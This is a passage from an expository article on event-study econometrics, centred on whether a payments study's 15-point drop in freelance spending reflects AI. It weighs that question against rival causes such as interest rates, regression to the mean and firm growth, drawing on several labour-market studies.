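The divorce study also illustrates why researchers should look at how an effect develops, not just how long it lasts. *Visualization, Identification, and Estimation in the Linear Panel Event-Study Design* (Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) compares two invented data sets with identical coefficients before the shock. In one, the earlier movement continues smoothly through the shock, while in the other the outcome jumps. The usual tests do not tell them apart, giving both a p-value of 0.22 for pre-trends and 0.76 for whether the effect has levelled off by the end.

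Freyaldenhoven and colleagues accept that someone can always attribute the entire path to an unmeasured cause. They therefore suggest plotting the least "wiggly" path such a cause could take and still fit the estimates, then asking whether it is believable. Their procedure finds the simplest polynomial curve statistically consistent with all the coefficients. For the smooth data, the curve is almost a straight line, which many slow processes could produce. The data with the jump require a curve that bends sharply just when the shock occurs, which is hard to explain without the shock.

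Researchers first have to check that their software did not create the bend. Roth simulated data in which the treatment has no effect and the gap grows by 0.5 every period. The traditional regression gives a straight line, but the default settings of one popular package produce a bend at the shock, and another package produces a jump. The first package compares each period before the shock with the one just before it, and each later period with the last one before the shock. A steady fall of 1.1 points a quarter would therefore appear as −1.1 in every quarter before the shock, then as −1.1, −2.2, −3.3 and so on.

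A sudden jump would be surprising in the payments study, since firms took time to learn what ChatGPT could do. This makes the study harder to interpret because, as Abadie and colleagues point out, diverging trends with no break at the time of the shock can look the same as slowly growing effects that began in anticipation of the shock.

The paths below all end at the 15-point drop that Stevens reports. The other numbers are invented.

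| Path | Q3 2022 | Q3 2023 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | A cause that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate step | 0 | −15 | −15 | −15 | Ramp's records stop recognising payments to a large marketplace |
| Levelling decline | −3 | −11 | −14 | −15 | Regression to the mean |
| Straight line | −1.7 | −6.1 | −10.6 | −15 | A steady drift away from freelancers |
| Steepening fall | 0 | −2 | −7 | −15 | Replacement by AI as AI spending rises |

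Comparing the fall in the first year of the table with the fall in the last year is a simple way to tell the four paths apart. The step falls by 15 points and then 0, the levelling decline by 8 and then 1, the straight line by about 4.4 both times, and the steepening path by 2 and then 8. The baseline cancels out of each fall, so noise in it has no effect. Each fall is measured from the third quarter of one year to the third quarter of the next, which removes stable seasonal differences. If each quarter's gap has independent noise with a standard error of 0.5 points, the difference between the two falls has a standard error of 1 point, which is small enough to distinguish all four paths.

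Each shape of decline can have more than one cause. AI could produce a decline that levels off if firms quickly replaced the easy work and kept freelancers for the rest. A steepening decline could be an artifact of Ramp's records, since its bill-payment business was growing very fast in 2025. Any decline must also level off as the share nears zero.

Comparing exposure groups would help distinguish an AI effect from regression to the mean. Stevens reports that more exposed firms increased their AI spending earlier. If AI caused the drop, their freelance spending probably should have started falling earlier too. Under the simple model of regression to the mean, every group's spending would follow the same path, scaled up or down.

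Significance tests are a poor substitute for this comparison. Suppose the top group's drop grows from 3 points to 15 and the middle group's from 0.4 to 2, all with standard errors of 0.9. Each group's initial drop is a fifth of its final one, but the top group's drop is significant from the beginning and the middle group's only at the end. Stevens reports the same pattern, with the middle group's drop significant only in the last period and the top group's in every period.

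That remark appears in a passage about the ratio of AI spending to freelance savings, so it could describe either the ratio or the freelance drop itself. If it describes the drop, freelance spending was already significantly lower in the first quarter that Stevens counts, which was before ChatGPT's release. A decline that levelled off or followed a straight line would fit that better than one that began near zero and steepened with AI spending.

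The aggregate figures suggest a later downturn, since growth in total marketplace spending became negative only by the third quarter of 2024. But the most exposed firms could have cut their spending earlier without it showing in the total.

Stevens could find out by plotting the top group's freelance dollars each quarter. If those dollars peaked in 2024, that would fit AI replacing freelancers quite well, because the same firms spent significantly more on AI in 2025. But any earlier fall in their freelance share would then have come from growth in their other recorded spending, so AI would probably explain only the later part of the 15-point drop. The evidence for a lasting cut in freelance spending would cover about five quarters instead of thirteen.

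### The cost of a long window

Tracking spending for longer after the shock makes it easier to rule out temporary causes of a drop, but it also leaves more time for other events with lasting effects. Suppose each quarter has a 5% chance of bringing an unrelated event that permanently changes how heavy users of freelancers spend relative to light users. The chance of at least one such event is about 10% after two quarters and 49% after thirteen.

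A long window also makes it harder to predict what would have happened without the shock. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues note that a trend is more likely to change over a very long period than a short one.

Shortening the window can also leave too little time for an effect to appear. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues point out that stock prices just before and just after a policy announcement can reveal what investors think of the policy, but employment on the day before and the day after a minimum-wage rise would reveal little about the consequences that matter. Freelance spending in December 2022 would reveal just as little about ChatGPT's effect, because few firms had had time to change how they worked.

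Stevens could show the trade-off by reporting the drop one, two and nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, instead of emphasising only the last quarter. If 9 of the 15 points had appeared by the end of 2023, events in 2024 and 2025 could explain only the other 6, unless the earlier drop would otherwise have faded. If only 2 points had appeared by then, those later events could explain almost the whole drop.

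## Other causes, and evidence that does not rest on the groups' past

Several lasting changes affected American firms in the year or so before ChatGPT's release. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. Technology companies were cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic, and the tax treatment of software development had changed. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, name all three as possible reasons for the slump in technical hiring that followed.

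Any of them might also have caused a large and lasting drop in freelance spending. Suppose that many of the firms that relied most on freelancers were start-ups funded by venture capital. Money was plentiful in late 2021, so they bought a lot of freelance work. When rates rose and investors became cautious, they cut freelancers first because that was the fastest cut to make. This would explain both the high quarter and the later drop without any role for AI. It also fits the dates, because rates began to rise in the third month of Stevens's six-month baseline and most of the increase came after the baseline ended.

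A budget squeeze could explain the drop only if it hit freelancers harder than other suppliers, because Stevens measures freelance spending as a share of all spending. An equal cut across the whole budget would leave that share unchanged. A squeeze could also have raised the share, since a firm that has frozen hiring may turn to freelancers to get the work done.

Economists have argued over the same rival explanation for much longer in research on jobs.

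### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP that cover millions of US workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could affect, and followed employment by age. In their August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

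The 19% is a relative effect, like the 15 points in the payments study. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a shortfall of 19%. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, blame interest rates instead in *Looking for the Ladder*. They examined 238 million US job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The peak came more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Employment follows vacancies with a delay, because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

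They also explain why employment would fall most among the young even if firms stopped hiring at every age. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at each age from 22 to 65, and firms hire nobody for a year but lay nobody off. Everyone gets a year older and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

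This mechanism can explain a lasting gap. If the occupation goes back to hiring 22-year-olds after the freeze, the missing year group is 23 the next year, and the shortfall stays at a quarter until that group turns 26. But a single freeze can't explain a gap that keeps growing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened* that the gap, by the same measure, was 15% in the data to July 2025. For it to widen after that, hiring must have stayed weak or weakened further.

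Perhaps the best evidence for the interest-rate explanation comes from early 2020. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell further than others in the first months of the pandemic, when generative AI could not have been the cause. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Exposure to AI therefore partly measures which industry someone works in, and industries respond differently to a downturn.

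In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) estimated the monthly risk of claiming unemployment benefits for each major occupation group and state from January 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations usually face a much lower risk than others. This gap began to narrow sharply in early 2022, and the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's launch instead of rising faster.

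Their regressions show how much the choice of date can matter. When they let the effect of exposure change only at ChatGPT's launch, the estimated change is large and highly significant. When they also let the effect vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the interest-rate term is significant and the ChatGPT term is not.

This is a serious warning for anyone who dates a shock to November 2022, but it is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. Rates were much higher after ChatGPT's launch than in nearly all of the earlier data, so the interest-rate and post-launch terms move together and are hard to separate in a regression. Some other lasting change that began in early 2022 might have fit the data just as well as the interest rate.

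Unemployment claims also miss much of what the payroll data measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, and a graduate who never got a job often can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and add evidence from more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates did, and these differences began before late 2022.

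Remote work, like interest rates, may also explain the drop. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe work by Lambert and Schindler, who argue that remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does, partly because it makes junior staff costlier to train. Jobs that people can do remotely tend to be jobs that AI can do, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.7. Suppose remote work were the only cause, and each standard-deviation increase in it cut junior employment by 10%. A regression that included only AI exposure would then show a false 7% cut for each standard-deviation increase in AI exposure. Including both measures removes this bias, but the 0.7 correlation makes the standard errors about 40% larger.

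### Controlling for shocks to the whole firm

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answered the argument about interest rates. Using estimates from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues, they found that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. But Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study as evidence that monetary policy hits workers in easily automated jobs hardest. Both readings may be correct, because the jobs that looked easy to automate in 2020 are not necessarily the ones a chatbot can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the study does not separate young workers from the rest, and that young workers may be more sensitive.

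Their stronger answer is to control for shocks to the whole firm by replacing the usual constant for each period, $\gamma_t$, with a separate constant for each firm in each period, $\gamma_{ft}$. The regression then compares young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month. If a software company freezes all hiring because its funding has run out, the constant absorbs the freeze. Only a change in the mix of workers within the firm can affect the coefficients.

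With this control, the decline in exposed occupations becomes notable only in 2024, not in late 2022 or 2023. The authors concede that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. The later decline was 13% in data through July 2025 and had grown to about 16% by October.

The latest reply from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in August 2026, is more cautious. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that account for firm-wide hiring still point in the same direction but depend more on how they specify the regression. The gap shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe their findings as patterns in the data, not as causal estimates.

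They still think that AI may matter. The gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, which rates alone do not easily explain. By November 2022 the relative position of exposed young workers had returned to about its pre-pandemic level, so the later fall did more than undo a pandemic boom. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and they persist after excluding technology firms and computer occupations.

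Both sides now accept that something other than AI contributed to the decline in 2022 and 2023, and they disagree mostly about what came later. The same division by date would be useful in the payments study, where AI spending rose late. Every rival explanation from 2022 could account for a drop in freelance spending that had mostly happened by the end of 2023, but fewer could account for one that happened mostly in 2024 and 2025.

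Stevens can't add the same control to his regression. He has only one freelance share for each firm in each quarter, so a separate constant for each firm-quarter pair would fit the data perfectly and leave no variation for estimating the effect. He would need a second kind of spending at the same firm to compare with freelance spending.

### Contract reviews scheduled before Copilot existed

Researchers can also deal with rival shocks by finding a reason for using AI that is unrelated to how a firm was doing. Raymond and Dillon used the dates when firms review their contracts with GitHub, a Microsoft company whose software many firms use to store and manage their code. (Dillon works at Microsoft Research.) In January 2023 GitHub launched a business version of Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests and explains code. At large firms, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve such a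 tool. They already meet at the regular contract reviews, so a firm could adopt Copilot most easily at its next review.

GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon used the schedule as of December 2022 to compare firms that had reached their first review with firms still waiting for theirs. Both groups faced the same interest rates and the same slump in technology at the time. The sample has monthly data from January 2021 to June 2025 on 5,414 multinational firms, which together employ 38% of US programmers.

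A year after the review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the hiring estimate runs from a fall of about 14% to one of less than half a percent. There was no significant change in the number of technical workers who left or in the total number employed.

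The 7.6% is an average over all reviewed firms, including the many that would have adopted Copilot anyway or did not adopt it at all. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall must come from the firms that the review induced to adopt. Dividing one effect by the other gives the effect on those firms:

$$\frac{-0.079}{0.193} \approx -0.41$$

The main result is a 7.6% fall in logarithms, which corresponds to a fall of about 34% in monthly hiring. With quarterly data, the estimated fall is 29%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the evidence for an effect comes from the 7.6% result, and the 29% is a rough guide to the effect's size.

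The same firms show what happens without the review dates. Raymond and Dillon also ran two conventional comparisons.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each firm's own adoption date | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters against non-adopters, before and after ChatGPT's launch | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Reviewed firms against firms still waiting, after one year | −7.6% | −1.6% (not significant) |

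A researcher using the second row could report that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on the outcome. Both results come from the boom before Copilot. Eventual adopters hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down sharply in 2022. Compared with that boom, their later hiring looks low. But the people they had hired mostly stayed, so their headcount looks high. (The third row measures the effect of a review rather than of adoption, so its size is not directly comparable with the others.)

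This design still assumes parallel trends, now between firms with earlier and later reviews. The reason to believe this assumption is how the review dates came about, and a flat pre-trend is only supporting evidence. The dates are not quite random. GitHub's sales staff had pursued the largest customers early in the calendar year, and the annual reviews stayed in those months, so firms with early reviews are larger. When Raymond and Dillon allowed outcomes to follow different paths by firm size and industry, the estimated effect on hiring changed by at most 0.008 log points, about a tenth of its size.

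For the estimate to be valid, contract reviews must also affect hiring only through Copilot, but a review might coincide with a firm's annual budget. Raymond and Dillon checked reviews that took place before Copilot's launch and found no effect on technical hiring. However, this test follows firms for only two quarters after a review, while the effect found after the launch appeared in the third and fourth quarters. The test would therefore miss a budget cut that took nine months to reduce hiring. They reply that a budget decision made at the review should start to affect hiring within two quarters.

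The second placebo test covers the full year. If firms were freezing white-collar hiring or buying AI tools of every kind around the time of the review, they should have hired fewer accountants too. Nearly all the firms employ accountants, and their accountant hiring was 0.035 higher in logs a year after the review, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The pattern across jobs is even harder to attribute to a general freeze, because the fall is concentrated among junior workers in coding-heavy roles. Among firms induced to adopt, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with no detectable fall for experienced software engineers or for engineers who maintain systems and infrastructure. A downturn might reduce hiring of all junior staff or all programmers, but there is no obvious reason it would affect only junior programmers.

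Raymond and Dillon then asked how much of the wider slump in technical hiring Copilot could explain. Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring at these firms fell 29%, from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter. Copilot accounts for 10% of the fall if they apply the 7.6% result to every firm, 19% if they apply the larger estimate only to firms that the reviews induced to adopt, and 51% if they apply it to every adopter. They conclude that contractions across whole occupations, which Copilot did not cause, explain at least half of the fall.

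"At least half" is not a strict limit, because the 51% depends on the larger estimate, which is imprecise. If the true effect were a 61% fall, which that estimate's confidence interval allows, the same arithmetic would attribute more than the entire decline to Copilot. The other causes also include other AI tools. The fall in hiring at firms that never adopted Copilot during the period does not depend on this arithmetic. Their monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7% to 1.8%, between January 2022 and December 2024. A study that attributed the whole fall in technical hiring since 2022 to AI would be counting a large decline that also happened without Copilot.

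This study does not cover freelancers, but it shows that AI can reduce what firms spend on a specific kind of labour, which makes the effect Stevens describes more plausible. It also shows that a large drop from other causes was under way at the same time. Raymond and Dillon suggest that other researchers use contract reviews in the same way. This would be difficult with Ramp's customers, because the approach depends on slow corporate purchasing, and a small firm can buy a chatbot subscription with a card in minutes.

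### Firms that choose when to buy AI

Kharazian and colleagues found that the heaviest buyers of AI grew by about 10%, but these firms had no such outside reason to adopt it. Each firm chose when to start paying for AI, and adopters already differed from other firms. In the year before adoption, median headcount growth was 8.9% among firms that went on to spend heavily on AI, compared with 1.6% among firms that never adopted it. About 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with fewer than 10% of the others.

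Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later removes much of this difference. Across all adopters, headcount in the two groups moved closely together before adoption. The match is worse for the heavy spenders, who produce the headline result. Three of their 11 coefficients before adoption differ significantly from zero. If the tests were independent, chance would produce three or more about 1.5% of the time, but the true figure is higher because the coefficients share a baseline.

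Firms' headcounts can match perfectly before adoption and still diverge afterward for reasons other than AI. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI subscriptions this month and hire steadily for the next two years, while a similar firm raises money and adopts AI a year later. Their headcounts match until the first firm adopts and then diverge, even if AI has no effect, because the funding led to both the purchase and the hiring. A test of past headcount cannot detect this, because the planned hiring has not yet begun.

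The size of the estimate is another reason to suspect this. The heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees and spent about $34 per employee a month on AI when they started, or roughly $11,000 a year for the firm. The estimated effect two years after adoption is 57%, or about 15 extra people, who would cost around $1.9 million a year at these firms' average salary. The two-year estimate is imprecise, but even the 10% average over the whole period means nearly three extra people and $340,000 a year in salaries. Steele and Cruz also doubt that such modest spending caused so much growth.

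The way Kharazian and colleagues define heavy spending may exaggerate the growth further. They divide a firm's early AI spending by its headcount in the month before adoption. A firm whose recorded headcount happened to be low that month is more likely to count as a heavy spender, and its headcount then tends to recover. This is regression to the mean, as in the payments study, but in the opposite direction.

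Their result doesn't strictly contradict Raymond and Dillon, who studied firms with more than 8,000 employees on average. AI might help a small company expand and let a large one hire fewer juniors. Whatever the reason, growth and AI spending go together, which matters for the payments study because growth alone can lower a firm's freelance share. If a firm's other spending grows by 57% along with its staff while its freelance budget stays the same, a freelance share of 20% falls to about 13.7%. The firm would look like one that had bought AI and dropped some of its freelancers.

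### What freelance platforms show

Platform studies avoid two of the problems in the payments study. They sort jobs by type of work instead of ranking clients by past spending, and they don't depend on which bills a client pays through Ramp.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a 21% relative fall in writing and coding posts and, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a 17% fall in posts for image creation after image-generating AI appeared. Those tools came out some months before ChatGPT, so a rival explanation would have to account for two falls that began at different times, each in work that a new tool could do. The researchers' results do not differ significantly whether they include or exclude the three job categories that failed their pre-trend check.

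Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed individual freelancers instead of job posts. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they used Upwork employment histories to compare freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT and image generators with less affected freelancers, and found declines in both employment and earnings. Earnings are the platform measure closest to what Stevens observes, because a freelancer's earnings are what clients pay. The number of posts could fall even if clients spent the same amount on fewer, larger projects.

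The other shocks of 2022 remain a concern. A slump in technology would reduce job posts for software work more than those for data entry, with or without ChatGPT. Job posts for writing and illustration are better evidence than those for coding because they depend less on how well technology companies are doing.

*AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance markets week by week and found that, after ChatGPT's release, the number of completed jobs fell where AI mainly replaced freelancers and rose where it mainly made them more productive. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues (2025) in which demand for work that AI can replace fell most for short jobs. In work that complements AI, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Two firms with the same freelance share in 2022 could therefore have responded differently,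 depending on the kind of work they bought.

The platform studies also found much smaller drops than the payments study. If the most exposed firms spent 20% of their budgets on freelancers, a 15-point drop would cut that share by three quarters. Demirci and his coauthors measured a 21% fall in posts after eight months. If posts had kept falling at that pace until the third quarter of 2025, the total fall would be a little over 60%. The two findings are compatible if the effect kept growing at its early rate and the heaviest users bought mostly writing and code. Otherwise, the platform studies support the direction of the drop but only part of its size.

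*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent evidence, though it comes from OpenAI and Upwork, two companies with an interest in the answer. The paper calculates AI intensity for 63 categories of work by dividing each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. It then compares this intensity with how the category's share of posts had changed by late 2025. The results fit substitution in 43 of the 63 categories, which either had high intensity and lost share or had low intensity and gained it. If categories were equally likely to gain or lose share whatever their intensity, about half would fit by chance.

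Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern. A category whose Upwork share was temporarily high in early 2023 gets a low intensity, because that share is the denominator, and then tends to lose share. Substitution predicts the reverse, so the bias would hide the pattern. But the comparison has no period before ChatGPT, so a category that was already declining in 2021 would look the same as one that began to decline when its clients discovered ChatGPT. Chin and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

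Platform data can also show how AI affects prices. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* reports that the number of freelancers in exposed markets fell by less than the demand for their work, so each job attracted more bids. If that competition lowered prices, a client would spend less on freelancers for the same amount of work. ChatGPT would still have caused the drop in spending, but the client would not have replaced any freelancers with AI. The three cents of AI spending per freelance dollar would then not measure what it costs to do a freelancer's job with AI.

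### AI spending and the gradient across groups

In the payments study, the firms that had relied most on freelancers also increased their AI spending most, which seems to support a causal drop in freelance spending. Regression to the mean in freelance spending would not explain the increase in AI spending. Neither would firms moving more of their bills onto Ramp, because that would lower AI's share of recorded spending as well as the freelance share.

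However, a common cause could explain it. The adopters that Kharazian and colleagues describe are disproportionately technical, fast-growing and funded by venture capital. If young companies of this kind were also the heaviest users of freelancers in early 2022, they would have bought more AI than other firms anyway and might have replaced freelancers with employees as they grew. Both changes would appear at the same firms without one causing the other.

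Stevens could look for substitution more directly by comparing firms in the same exposure group that bought different kinds of freelance work. If AI caused the drop, firms that had paid for writing should have cut their spending more than firms that had paid for video editing. The firms' shared youth and funding would not explain this difference. Ramp's records itemize some payments, so a rough version of this comparison might be possible.

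The other supportive result is that the drop is larger in more exposed groups, at about 15 points in the highest quartile and 2 in the next. The rival explanations also predict this pattern, though researchers often treat a larger response to a larger dose as a sign of causation. Suppose that, compared with the lowest quartile, the freelance share started 45 points higher in the top quartile and 6 points higher in the next. If AI replaced a third of freelance work in every quartile, these gaps would shrink by 15 and 2 points. Regression to the mean would shrink them by the same amounts if a third of each gap was temporary, and so would growth in recorded spending that lowered every firm's share by a third.

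The gradient would be informative if the dose were something other than past freelance spending. Raymond and Dillon use such a dose. They had an AI model score how much coding each technical role involved, based on descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch. Among junior workers, one standard deviation more coding went with about 7% less hiring a year after the review. There was no such relationship among experienced workers. Because the score is based on the content of the work, not a firm's recent hiring, a temporary burst of hiring can't produce the gradient.

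### Spending that AI should not affect

The accountants in the Copilot study are an example of a control outcome, something that the rival shock should affect but the treatment should not. If the same event study run on the control outcome shows a similar drop, the original drop probably has a cause other than the treatment.

Stevens could compare freelance spending with spending that AI can't easily replace, such as printing or couriers. A start-up short of cash would presumably cut both. Subtracting the change in printing and courier spending from the change in freelance spending would remove anything that affects both equally at a given firm. The firm-wide control in the payroll study has the same purpose.

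A researcher using other spending categories as controls would have to measure them in dollars, not as shares of the budget. When the freelance share falls from 20% to 5%, the rest of the budget rises from 80% to 95%, and a category that had 8% now has 9.5% even if the firm spends the same amount on it. Every control category would then seem to grow at the firms that cut freelance spending.

Suppose that freelance spending in the top group fell by 60% relative to the lowest group, while spending on printing and couriers fell by 20%. If a budget squeeze reduced both by the same proportion, it cut freelance spending to 80% of its earlier relative level, and something else halved that to 40%. More than half of the firms stopped paying marketplaces, and zero has no logarithm, so the researcher should compare group totals rather than average the logarithms of individual firms, and check that a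 few large firms do not determine the totals.

If firms pay for both categories by card, this comparison would also solve another problem, because bills that arrive on Ramp later don't affect either category and ordinary growth should raise both.

Business travel would be a bad control category because it was still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so almost any other spending would seem to fall sharply relative to it. Software would be bad because AI may replace some of it and increase the need for the rest. A category that never responds to a squeeze would also be bad, since it would stay flat whether or not one had occurred. Stevens could check in his own data whether spending on the category was also unusually high at the most exposed firms in late 2021. If cheap money caused the high quarter, other discretionary spending should have been high as well.

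### Measuring the rival cause through another variable

Plain subtraction works only if the rival cause affects both kinds of spending equally. Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, show how to manage without that condition by using the movement before the shock. They write the outcome $y$ and a second variable $x$, the covariate, as

$$y_{it} = \beta z_{it} + \gamma \eta_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad x_{it} = \lambda \eta_{it} + u_{it}$$

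where $z$ is the policy, $\eta$ is a rival cause that nobody observes, and $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are noise. The covariate responds to the rival cause but not to the policy. In studies of the minimum wage and teenage employment, for example, $\eta$ could be the strength of the local economy and $x$ the employment of adults, few of whom earn the minimum.

Adding $x$ to the regression as a control variable removes only part of the bias unless $x$ follows the rival cause almost perfectly. Subtracting $x$ from $y$ works only if $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues instead estimate the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\lambda$ by comparing how far $x$ and $y$ moved before the policy, when only the rival cause could have moved them systematically. They then multiply the later movement in $x$ by this ratio and subtract the result from $y$.

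For an event study with one informative early quarter, the estimated effect in quarter $s$ is

$$\hat\tau_s = \hat\beta^{\,y}_s - \frac{\hat\beta^{\,y}_{\text{early}}}{\hat\beta^{\,x}_{\text{early}}}\,\hat\beta^{\,x}_s$$

Suppose the freelance gap was 3 points above its baseline in late 2021 and 15 points below it in 2025, while the gap in a control category was 0.5 points above its baseline and then 1 point below. The 2021 gaps imply that the rival cause moves freelance spending six times as much as control spending. It therefore accounts for 6 of the 15 points in 2025, which leaves an effect of 9. The estimated effect would be the full 15 points if the control category had been at its baseline in 2025, and zero if it had been 2.5 points below.

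Unlike the bounds on size, this calculation doesn't need a limit on how far the untreated gap could have moved after the shock, because the covariate is still observed in 2025 and shows what the rival cause did. In their main example, households in Rhode Island tended to join SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, after their incomes had fallen, and poorer households buy more store-brand food. A straight line through the months before joining would suggest that incomes went on falling, but the income data show that they recovered.

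After accounting for income, the estimated fall in the store-brand share of food spending due to SNAP grew from 0.44 to 0.70 percentage points. The estimated effect on total spending on food at home changed little, from $86 a month to $84. In simulations, drawing a straight line through the pre-trend always gave biased results, and an ordinary pre-trend test detected the rival cause less than 30% of the time, even where that cause lasted longest.

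The method needs a clear pre-trend in the covariate, so the high quarter in the payments study is useful here. If the control category had not moved in late 2021, there would be no ratio to calculate. A small movement is almost as bad, because it makes the ratio imprecise. In the example, if the 0.5 points had a standard error of 0.2, the rival cause could account for anywhere from about 3 points of the drop to more than the full 15.

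The correction also requires a single rival cause operating both before and after the shock. If website projects caused the high quarter and the growth of Ramp's bill payments caused the later drop, the ratio from 2021 cannot be used to correct the 2025 estimate. The covariate also must not respond to AI. Headcount would be a convenient measure of a firm's growth, and Ramp has already linked its payments to employment records. But Kharazian and colleagues argue that AI makes firms hire more, and Raymond and Dillon find that it makes them hire fewer junior programmers. If either is right, correcting for headcount would also remove part of the effect that Stevens wants to measure, or add to it.
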